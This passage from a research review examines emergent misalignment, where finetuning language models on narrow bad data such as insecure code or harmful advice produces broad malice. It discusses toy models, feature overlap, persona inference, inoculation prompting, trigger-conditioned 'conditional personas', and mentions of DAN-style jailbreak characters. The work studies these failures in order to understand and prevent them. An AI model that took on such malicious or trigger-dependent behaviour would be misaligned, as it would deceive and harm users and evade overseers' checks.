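The toy model can learn the narrow solution if the data rule out the broad one, but the narrow solution is further from the starting weights and training reaches it slowly. Adding an example with input (3, 0) and target 0 forces w₁ to be zero, so w₂ must be 1. With one example of each kind, gradient descent quickly brings the output to about 0.5 both inside and outside the domain, then separates the two outputs about 38 times more slowly.

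Kaczér and colleagues tested something similar in real models. They finetuned the models on bad examples about code, law, medicine and security, mixed with harmless conversations that made up 1% to 50% of the data. Randomly chosen conversations reduced broad misalignment only moderately and made the models less coherent.

Choosing the conversations carefully worked better. For each candidate conversation, Kaczér and colleagues computed

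(L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where L_al is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, L_mis is the average of the same loss over several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the good answer much less probable than an aligned one does. They also removed refusals, which scored highly but made the finetuned models less coherent on ordinary questions. Mixing in the remaining top-scoring conversations gave the best overall results of the methods they compared. It prevented most of the broad misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow bad behaviour.

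In the toy model, how strongly an outside example corrects the broad solution depends on its input. For the input (3, 0), the broad solution gives 0.9 where the target is 0. For (0.3, 0), it gives only 0.09, and the example pulls w₁ towards zero a hundredth as strongly. Many randomly chosen conversations may be like this second input, too unlike the bad examples to correct what the model learns from them.

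Kaczér and colleagues also tested a penalty on drift from the original model, computed on the finetuning examples. It prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour. This matches the toy model, where penalising the output on medical inputs shrinks both weights in proportion, so the output elsewhere remains 90% of the output on medical inputs. To separate the domains, the training signal has to include something from outside the finetuning domain.

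### What the toy leaves out

The toy model is linear and its features are fixed, whereas language models are nonlinear and finetuning can change their features. The theory is more complicated even for small networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the smallest-norm solution in such a network may be a linear fit to only some of the training examples, and that the data determine which ones.

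The optimiser also affects the output elsewhere. Most finetuning uses a version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In the toy example, Adam would move both weights at the same speed and stop at (0.25, 0.25). The output elsewhere would then be 0.75 instead of 0.9, even with the same data and model.

The toy model also gets the timing wrong for insecure code. From the first update, its output on other inputs is 90% of its output on medical inputs, so the broad and narrow behaviour grow together. Schreiber and Goldstein found that significant misalignment appeared only after their models had learned most of the coding skill. Part of this delay may come from the measurement, since bad answers can become much more probable before any appear in the judged samples. But that would not explain why misalignment from medical advice appeared so much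 earlier in training.

The toy model's main limitation is that it assumes the shared feature is large, which is what needs explaining. Nothing in it is specific to bad behaviour, so it also predicts that harmless behaviour will spread just as easily, and there is some evidence that it does. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and measured the changes in other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, much of this spillover did not depend on which trait was trained. The changes caused by training on no particular trait had a correlation of 0.58 with the spillover from supervised finetuning. Some of the breadth of emergent misalignment may therefore be a general effect of finetuning.

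### Searching for a narrower solution

If training is strongly biased toward the broad solution, changing how the model is trained should not easily produce a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tested this in two steps.

In tests of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 with several kinds of training data, misalignment in most cases rose as training loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. Models that fitted the narrow data better tended to behave worse elsewhere.

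Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning rate schedule, which sets how large the weight updates are at each stage of training. Making the updates large again partway through can push a model out of one solution and into another. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large alignment gap within such a pair would suggest that the better run had found a narrower solution.

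The largest gaps on questions about harmful topics, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment score | Largest gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The gaps on small question sets are mostly noise. Each figure is the largest difference among many pairs of runs, so it comes from the pair most affected by chance. Chance has less effect when there are more questions. With all 320 questions, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and the average alignment score was about 18. On 200 general user questions, the largest gaps were about 4 points. Training loss still predicted misalignment well, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

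None of these schedules led to a solution that fitted the financial data as well and spread much less, but such a solution may still exist. In the toy example, gradient descent ends at (0.3, 0.1) under any schedule that converges, because changing the size of the steps does not change their direction. No schedule would reach the narrow solution (0, 1), even though it fits the data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broad.

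The test also covered just one model, one dataset and LoRA finetuning. Other experiments have found narrower solutions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu limited what the model could change with a penalty on 20 latents, and Kaczér and colleagues changed the training data with selected conversations. It is therefore probable that narrow solutions exist but that training on the bad examples alone rarely reaches them. This fits the preference claim, though the schedule test did not measure the size or stability of any solution.

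### Overlapping features

The toy model needs something that connects the training domain with other domains. One candidate is overlap between the directions representing different features. Some overlap is unavoidable in a model with more features than dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team measured the similarity between the training data, including the answers, and a harmful direction, and confirmed that the shared geometry pushes the model's output towards harm.

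A little more arithmetic shows what overlap can and cannot explain. Let u be the direction for the trained behaviour and v the direction for harmful behaviour in general, both of length one, with cosine similarity c. Raising the activation by 1 along u also raises it by c along v. To get the same increase along u with no change along v, the update has to include a correction, and its squared length grows from 1 to

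1 / (1 − c²).

With a cosine of 0.3, almost a third of the change carries over to general harmfulness, but an update that avoids this needs only 10% more squared length. In the toy model, the medical and outside inputs have a cosine of about 0.95, which gives the factor of ten. A modest overlap can therefore make bad behaviour spread when nothing in the data discourages it, but it cannot make the narrow solution much harder to learn. If Soligo and colleagues are right that the narrow solution takes a substantially larger change, the overlap must be large.

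One way to look for overlap in a real model is to compare gradients. The gradient of a training example shows how training on it would change the weights, so two examples with similar gradients push the model in similar directions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with those of harmful answers written by models finetuned on insecure code, and tested how well this similarity alone identified the insecure examples. The connection was clear in a Mistral model, with an AUROC of 0.865, but weak in a Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.604, where 0.5 is chance. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the harmful answers could contain traces of the insecure-code training.

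Harmless data also produces weight updates that overlap with those for harmful answers. Nadaf compared the first weight update from different datasets with the change in weights that would most quickly make misaligned answers more probable. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, both thousands of times the value for a random direction. It seems that any training on ordinary text would produce much of this overlap.

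The overlap account also predicts that if training on one trait raises another, training on the second should raise the first by a similar amount, because a cosine is the same in both directions. Results on this are mixed. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports that spillover in the two directions correlated at 0.56 under a reinforcement learning method but at only 0.18 under supervised finetuning, which most emergent-misalignment studies use. Noise may have lowered the second figure, and features may differ in how easily training changes them. Still, fixed overlap between pairs of features does not seem to be enough to predict where behaviour will spread.

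### Features that prompts share

Behaviour could also spread because the prompts are alike. A model that learns to answer medical questions badly may associate bad answers with properties those questions share with many others, such as being a request for advice. Zhao and colleagues call their version of this idea the "piggyback" hypothesis. The toy's shared feature is also a property of the question rather than the answer.

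Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this in the model's activations on prompts, before it had written anything. They recorded how finetuning shifted the activations on training prompts and found the 128 main directions of those shifts. Combinations of these directions reproduced the shifts on test prompts with an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, measured at each prompt's last token. Finetuning on financial advice or insecure code therefore changed the model's activations in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated prompts.

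The similarity was greater for test prompts that already resembled the training prompts in the original model. At layer 32, halfway through the network, a curve based on this resemblance explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training shifts reproduced each test prompt's own shift, while resemblance to random directions explained about 3%. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. These averages come from only three combinations of model, training data and test questions. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on models finetuned on good advice, which might show the same pattern.

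*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* helps identify which shared properties matter. The researchers wrote bad answers for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising one). They finetuned a model on each of the 12 combinations and tested every model on all 12. Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and the domain made less difference. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the assistant tell the user what to do.

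Results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct show how much more the task mattered. These are the misalignment rates averaged over all 12 test combinations:

| Models grouped by | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Training task | Summaries 24.2%, critiques 46.7%, advice 52.3%, tutoring 62.7% |
| Training domain | Sports 45.5%, medicine 46.1%, finance 47.9% |

A model trained on misleading medical summaries typically misbehaves much less than one trained on bad medical advice, even though the subject is the same. Part of the reason may be that a summary leaves less room for a harmful answer. In the toy example, the request for advice would be the large shared feature, and the medical subject would be the small marker. This may also explain why emergent misalignment seems so broad in the usual tests, since many of them ask the model for advice or opinions.

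### Tasks the model has learned well

The same study tested whether behaviour spreads further when the model is good at the trained task. The researchers could not cleanly vary how good a finished language model was at the task, so they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on an artificial language.

Each prompt in this language begins with a label for the task, followed by a sequence of three to six "steps", which stand for ideas. The prompt's domain determines which steps can occur and which steps can follow each one. The task determines which steps the model must repeat, and every task has two valid answers. In one task, for example, one valid answer is the last step in the sequence and the other is the first. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained the model on both kinds, finetuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and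 then trained it for ten updates on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

The misaligned answers spread to the same task in other domains, and they spread further for tasks that the model had performed more accurately before this last step. Harder tasks were also harder to misalign in the training domain, which could have produced this pattern. When the researchers divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the training domain, the trend weakened but did not disappear, though it is based on only six tasks.

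One tentative explanation is that a model performs a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing that computation in one domain changes it in all of them. If the model has learned a task less well, it may use a separate computation in each domain, and finetuning can change one without affecting the others. A narrow solution would then be easy to find because the model's knowledge of the task was already divided by domain.

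Pretraining also affected how much misalignment spread, but only for difficult tasks. In a second artificial language, the researchers raised the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, 15% to 18% of answers outside the trained combination were misaligned, regardless of that share. For the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15%. Earlier exposure to the bad answers may have helped the model build a shared way of producing them.

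These experiments show that a narrow change can spread widely in a model that has no characters to imitate and no notion of harm, and that a single direction can control such a change. In the first artificial language, adding one direction to the aligned model's activations cut its aligned answers from 96% to 23% across all tasks and domains, and its misaligned answers rose correspondingly. Finding a direction that makes a language model behave badly on many topics is therefore not enough to show that the model has adopted a persona.

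It is less clear how far the result applies to large models. If well-learned tasks spread misalignment further, more capable models should show broader effects. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, but other studies did not. The artificial experiment also measured how one task spreads across domains, whereas in the most surprising cases of emergent misalignment, training on one task affects behavior on a very different one.

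### What each explanation can account for

Shared prompt features best explain why models trained on bad advice in one area give bad advice in another. A request for help with money resembles a request for help with an illness, so it is not surprising that training on bad medical advice leads to bad financial advice. Shared features explain less about insecure code, because a request to complete a Python function has little in common with a question about ruling the world. Resemblance between prompts still matters there, since Li and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code misbehave less on prompts further from their training data. But this resemblance does not explain why malice spreads rather than, for example, carelessness.

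Overlap between features can explain why training on bad code leads to malice, if the model represents the two in similar directions. It explains Betley and colleagues' educational control less easily. Only the user's request differed there, so the overlap would have to depend on the request as well as the code. Skill at the task might explain why some datasets cause broader changes than others, but it does not determine whether those changes are good or bad.

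These mechanisms could all operate in the same model. The training data could also act as evidence about their author, which could lead the model to represent insecure code and malice together. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers, researchers could finetune one model on harmful answers to a set of medical questions and another on odd but harmless answers to the same questions. If the prompts alone determine how far a behaviour spreads, the odd behaviour should spread to other topics as widely as the harmful behaviour. If the harmful behaviour spreads much further, the cause must lie in how the model represents the content of the answers.

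## Training data as evidence about the author

According to the inference account, training on bad answers changes the model's representation of their author, which affects its responses on every topic. Training on the same answer can therefore have different effects depending on the request it follows, as in Betley and colleagues' educational control.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general view of AI assistants, and credits earlier writers with its main parts. During pretraining, a model has to predict the words of many different people, so it learns to simulate them. In one example, a base model continues a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what David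 wants and what Linda does not know.

On this view, the assistant is another such character. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a pretrained model as having a probability distribution over possible assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each later training example raises the probability of characters who would give that answer to that prompt and lowers the probability of the rest. Someone who puts a vulnerability into a stranger's code might be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic, so training on such code makes all of these characters more probable.

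That list fits the sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but Marks and colleagues wrote it after those results appeared, so the list wasn't a prediction of them. A theory that allows several bad characters can also fit many different outcomes.

In Betley and colleagues' best example of author inference, which involves no bad behaviour, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names and a count of 38 states are connected mainly because the same people wrote about both. Even if the two have overlapping features in the model, shared authorship is still the likely reason.

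According to Marks and colleagues, a model still has a distribution over characters after training, rather than a single consistent character, and the conversation can change which one it plays. They leave open whether the assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does.

### A Bayesian illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference would work. Suppose the probability that the assistant is a bad adviser starts at 1%, and a bad adviser is twice as likely as a good one to give each answer in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a bad adviser after n examples are

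(0.01 / 0.99) × 2ⁿ.

After seven examples, the odds that the adviser is bad are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%. After ten, they are 1,024 to 99, or 91%. If the user has asked for vulnerable code to show a class, a good adviser would supply it as readily as a bad one. The likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 2, and the probability stays at 1% however many examples follow.

This calculation leaves out an adviser who is bad at medicine but good at everything else. Such a character fits bad medical advice exactly as well as a generally bad adviser does, so the examples cannot change their relative probability. If the generally bad adviser was ten times as probable at the start, it is still ten times as probable at the end. The inference account therefore works only if characters who are bad in only one area are rare among those learned in pretraining. Similarly, the explanation based on the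 size of weight changes works only if the narrow solution requires a larger change than the broad one.

Gradient descent changes weights to lower a loss and does not store a probability for each character, so finetuning does not literally perform this calculation. The calculation also predicts far too strong an effect. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, 6,000 independent examples would make a bad author practically certain, but GPT-4o still gave mostly normal answers after training on that many examples of insecure code, though those examples may be too alike to count as independent evidence. The predicted timing is also wrong. Most of the change in the calculation comes within a few examples, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment from insecure code appear late in training. The calculation is useful mainly for showing why the same answer can have different effects after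 different requests.

### Training on a character

If finetuning spreads bad behaviour by changing the model's character, training on answers with an obviously bad character should spread it more than training on mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They instructed GPT-5 to be evil, to flatter the user or to make things up when answering Wang and colleagues' user questions about health, careers and car maintenance, and collected 6,000 answers for each combination of character and subject. They trained the models on these answers and, as a baseline, on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

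Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment than training on the incorrect advice. The incorrect advice lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the evil answers barely changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from a change in disposition rather than from damaged knowledge.

The result about knowledge is more convincing than the comparison of misalignment. The incorrect advice hardly misaligned either model, although Vetter and colleagues had misaligned the same Llama model with subtly harmful advice. Su and colleagues counted only clear malice or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, which may explain part of the gap. Their evil dataset also tests something different from insecure code. GPT-5 was told to show open malice in every answer, so a model trained on those answers does not have to infer a bad character from indirect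 signs. All three characters carried over to subjects outside the training data, but the evil one did so more weakly.

Su and colleagues also measured the Qwen model's activations along a persona vector for evil. The evil answers shifted the activations further along this vector than the incorrect advice did, and larger shifts were associated with more evil behaviour. They describe this evidence as correlational because they did not intervene on the vector.

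### Misalignment from a reward alone

Language models wrote the bad answers in most of these datasets, usually because a researcher had told them to be wrong. A sceptic could therefore argue that finetuning copies a misaligned state from the model that wrote the data. A long answer contains plenty of information about its author, including tone and word choice.

Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. The reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers on code, health, law and car maintenance, and a grader scored each with a single number. The grader rewarded inaccurate answers in some runs and accurate ones in others. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the team evaluated the latest checkpoint that stayed under fixed limits on incoherence. Misalignment at those checkpoints was still significant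 in many of the subjects.

A reward is a single number and cannot describe a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify". A reward could, however, select a character that the model can already play. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the model's answers come from a bad character who is wrong 80% of the time, and the rest come from the normal assistant, who is wrong 4% of the time. The bad character then produces about 17% of the wrong answers, so rewarding wrong answers strengthens it far more than its 1% share of all answers would suggest. This calculation is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 20.

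This mechanism depends on what the model does before training, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model gives. That may be why only reinforcement learning made helpful-only models more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Wang and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it separately.

In their written reasoning, some of these models named "AntiGPT" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT instead. People had written about some of these characters before the experiment, and the grader's number could not have supplied their names, so the models must have learned them earlier, as the inference account requires. However, the models named such a character in only some of their reasoning, and a model could mention a persona to justify a wrong answer it would have given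 anyway.

### The first weight update

If the link between bad code and bad character exists before finetuning, it should affect the very first weight update. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The optimiser he used, Adam, begins by moving every weight by practically the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The direction of the first step on a dataset D is therefore

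u = −sign(∇L_D),

where L_D is the loss on that dataset. Nadaf then computed

R = ∇M · u,

where M is the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers to an unrelated question. If R is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one.

R was higher for insecure code than for the educational version of the same code in 69% of the 75 groups of questions. The average difference was statistically reliable but small, about 7% of the effect the two versions shared.

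The prediction holds for this comparison, but other datasets do not follow the expected order. Harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did. When Nadaf kept the insecure code but destroyed its relation to the prompts, the push from the code, measured as a cosine, grew by about 65%. If the size of the push measured how much evidence the data gave of a bad author, harmless chat should have had the smallest push. Most of the push must come from something else, which Nadaf has not identified. The comparison with identical code avoids much of this problem, though the two sets of requests differ in wording as well as intent.

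The small difference at the first step also did not appear in the finished models' responses. After 375 steps, the judge rated the educational models' responses misaligned at least as often as those of the insecure-code models. The first step helped predict which questions' margins would move during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because some margins move easily under any training. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a bad author.

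Nadaf also measured the complete weight changes in Turner's published test models, which are clearly misaligned. When scaled to the same length as a first training step on insecure code, these changes pointed towards misaligned answers five to seven times less strongly than that step did. Much of what makes a model misaligned must therefore happen later in training, in ways that the first step does not show.

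### Spreading bad data over more subjects

Bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount of bad advice on one. Nadaf trained a model on about 230,000 tokens of bad data spread over medicine, finance, sports and code. For comparison, he trained a separate adapter on each subject's share of the data and added the four adapters' weight changes together without further training. He also trained a model on a harmless mixture of the same size and spread.

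The table shows, in nats, how much each procedure raised the log-probability of fixed answers. The margins and the harmless mixture's figure for aligned answers follow from the differences Nadaf reports.

| Procedure | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data on four subjects, trained together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Four single-subject adapters, added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
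| Harmless data with the same spread | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Nadaf decided in advance to use the first column as his main measure and to count a gain as large only if it reached about 44 nats. On that measure, training on the four subjects together had an effect 12.6 nats (about a tenth) larger than adding the separate adapters, well below his threshold.

The result reverses on the full margin, where training together is 9.2 nats behind. It made the misaligned answers more probable, but the aligned answers gained even more. Nadaf has not found out why aligned answers gain probability under all of these procedures. His other comparison gives the same result on both measures, with the bad mixture ahead of the harmless one by 13.0 and 6.3 nats. This shows that bad data matter, but not that spreading them over more subjects does.

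The sum of the adapters is also a weak baseline. Weight changes from separate training runs can interfere with one another, and here three of the four single adapters each increased misaligned answers more than the sum did. Training on all the data together could beat the sum because it avoids this interference, even if the model infers nothing about an author.

The judged answers are only weak evidence that spreading bad data across subjects makes misalignment worse, even in this one model. Training on the bad mixture produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the harmless mixture and an average of 15.4% for the single-subject models. The difference between the bad mixture and the single-subject average was not statistically reliable. A model trained on just finance and code reached 41.0%, although under the inference account four subjects should produce more misalignment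 than two.

### The flat direction that Nadaf did not find

Nadaf also tested whether the loss is unusually flat along the directions that change the model's character. If it were, a small amount of evidence could move the character a long way at almost no cost. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly as

c|t|ᵏ,

where t is the distance moved and c is a constant. An ordinary direction has k = 2, and a flat one has a larger k, so that the loss barely rises at first.

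Nadaf measured k as 2.001 in the eight-dimensional "write core" he had built from the weight changes of misaligned models, and as 2.002 in a random set of directions. His method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial example with k = 4, so it should have detected a flat direction if there was one. The write core was steeper than the random directions, with about seven times their total curvature.

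This counts against a version of the account in which the character changes easily because the loss is flat. The Bayesian argument does not depend on that version. If a model uses its representation of the author on every topic, changing that representation could disturb many predictions, which would make the loss steeper. But the write core may be steep simply because Nadaf chose directions that finetuning had used heavily. He has not checked whether the directions used by harmless finetuning are just as steep.

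### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes what a training example implies about its author without changing the answer in the example. During finetuning, the researcher adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before testing the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praising the performance teaches the child to act, without encouraging bullying the way that praising real bullying would.

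In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English but often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code, examples of reward hacking or unpopular aesthetic preferences had made models broadly misaligned. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The aesthetic preferences are harmless, but the researchers suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of ill intent, which the prompt accounts for.

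In two experiments, the prompt worked best when it described what the training answers did. In the first, on insecure code, a prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. In the second, the training answers contained insecure code only when the user's message included a special trigger. The plain "malicious, evil" prompt was then much less effective than one stating that the assistant was evil only when the message contained an unusual token.

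These results fit the inference account, but they also fit a simpler explanation that Tan and colleagues give. If the prompt already makes the bad answers likely, training changes the weights less. Preventative steering works the same way, but with an added vector instead of a sentence. On this explanation, the prompt doesn't need to excuse the behaviour as long as it makes the behaviour more likely. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is hardly an excuse, unlike the teacher's request in the educational data. To explain the effect of that prompt, the inference account has to treat the model's malice as obedience to an instruction, which would reveal little about its character when the instruction is absent.

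Tan and colleagues also tested prompts that name a character the model already knows about. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then finetuned it again on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective at suppressing the learning of capitals. Knowledge about a character can therefore change what the model learns from the same answers, though not reliably.

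Nadaf's measurement of the first training step gives some evidence that inoculation does more than weaken learning. An inoculation prompt reduced that step's push towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The inoculation prompt changed the direction of the update as well as its size. He did not train these models to the end, so it is unclear whether the change would last.

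### Misalignment behind a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues found that a later prompt can often bring out a bad character even when a prompt or some good data was used in training to prevent it. This would be unexpected if those measures had removed the model's reason to infer a bad author. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

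Training on good data afterwards was more effective, but some misalignment remained. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt.

The Bayesian illustration can account for this if it includes a character who is bad only in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Good conversations are then evidence against an assistant who is bad everywhere, but not against this character. Dubiński and colleagues call the result a "conditional persona". Su and colleagues produced one deliberately by training models on 500 evil answers to prompts containing a trigger and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The finished models behaved almost normally unless the trigger appeared.

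The meaning of the context can affect how a finetuned model behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and colleagues trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told it was 1984, the year the first film is set, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The date could have this effect only because the model had learned about the films.

Inoculated models depend on context in a cruder way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, and it later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they used data that normally led the model to identify as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had a particular format. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models almost never claimed to be Hitler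 without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the claim back at substantial rates.

This last result is hard to explain with the inference account. An instruction not to adopt unexpected characters should make the model less likely to adopt the Hitler persona, not more. The models seem to have responded partly to words the two prompts share, which is closer to behavior spreading between similar prompts than to reasoning about an author. However, the effect varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

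Inoculation can leave less misalignment behind when the training answers are closer to what the model would have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual misalignment questions were misaligned under that prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer caused any misalignment. Using a model's own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also reduced the remaining misalignment but did not eliminate it.

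In tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was greater when the training answers were less probable for the model. Even if an inoculation prompt tells the model to give false answers, much about another model's false answers cannot be predicted from the prompt, including their wording and style. Finetuning has to change the weights to fit these remaining features, and later prompts may bring out some of that change.

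## Whether one persona describes the result

Papers on emergent misalignment often speak of "the" misaligned persona, as if finetuning on any bad data switched on the same character. This is a stronger claim than that finetuning uses some representation of bad character, and it makes predictions about behaviour. Suppose that training on a dataset D switches on one character with strength g(D), and that this character answers question q with badness h(q). If the normal assistant's badness is close to zero, the finetuned model's average badness on that question is

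B(q, D) = g(D) · h(q).

If a single persona describes the result, different training datasets should change how badly the model behaves overall but not which questions bring out its worst answers. A system prompt can also switch on a persona, so a model told to be evil should misbehave on much the same questions as a finetuned one. Models trained on different data have different latent signatures and misalignment directions, which already counts against the single-persona account, but several studies have tested it more directly by looking at behaviour.

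### Badness and distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. They took 2,000 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Many prompts leave little room for an evil answer, so they had a small Qwen model answer all of them under an evil system prompt and kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for evil. They then finetuned six models on insecure code or on Turner's medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset.

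For each prompt, they computed its distance from the training data in the model before finetuning:

d(q) = 1 − cos(x_q, μ),

where x_q is the activation at the prompt's last token and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and averaged the finetuned model's evil scores in each bin. The Spearman correlation between distance and evil, which compares rankings, averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. Prompts further from the training data drew less evil answers. The same correlation was only −0.07 before finetuning, so the original models did not already answer the nearer prompts worse.

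Distance predicts individual answers much less well than this figure suggests, because the correlations appear to be between bin averages. Suppose distance explains a share s of the variance in the scores of single prompts. Averaging 20 prompts keeps that part and divides the rest by 20, so the squared correlation between bins is

r² = s / (s + (1 − s)/20).

A correlation of −0.73 then corresponds to an s of about 0.05. If the relationship is roughly linear, distance explains only about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. Some of the rest must be noise, since the team sampled one answer per prompt and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.60 with human scores on 200 answers. Random judging errors would weaken the correlation with distance rather than create it.

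Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though they found the pattern at many layers. When they used straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the correlation changed sign for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code. They attribute this to the lengths of that model's activations, which vary widely between prompts and dominate the straight-line distance.

A more serious problem is that prompts near the training data may leave more room for bad answers. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how open-ended each prompt was, and for all three advice datasets the more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data. A persona that was equally strong on every prompt would then also give more bad answers near the data. They found no such strong relationship for insecure code, so the four code settings are better evidence that the training data themselves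 affect where misbehaviour appears.

Distance could also explain why the format of the data matters. The advice datasets lie close together in the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, far from insecure code, and the usual test questions are conversational. Rewriting bad advice as code should therefore weaken its effect on those questions, which fits the average drop of 52.5% that Li and colleagues found when they changed only the format. Rewriting insecure code as advice should also increase misalignment, but Li and colleagues are unclear about whether it did. They conclude that the advice format is more harmful, yet they also describe drops after conversions in both directions. If rewriting weakens the data whichever format it starts in, part of the 52.5% is unrelated to distance. Either way, the drop is compatible with a persona account, because some datasets could activate the persona less strongly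 than others.

### A character that appears only sometimes

The distance pattern rules out a character that is equally strong on every prompt, but not one that finetuning brings out more often on prompts like the training data. The strength g(D) in the formula would then become g(q, D), because it would also depend on the question q. Dubiński and colleagues' models are an example, since they misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training context.

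The spread of answers to a single question gives some evidence about this. If a bad character appears in a fraction of the answers, most should be harmless and a few very harmful. If finetuning makes every answer slightly worse, the scores should cluster just below normal. Zhang and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of harmlessness scores, from 0 to 100, for a Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on insecure code. On one version of the question about making a quick buck, the average was 73.7 and the standard deviation 37.1. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is

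√(73.7 × 26.3) ≈ 44,

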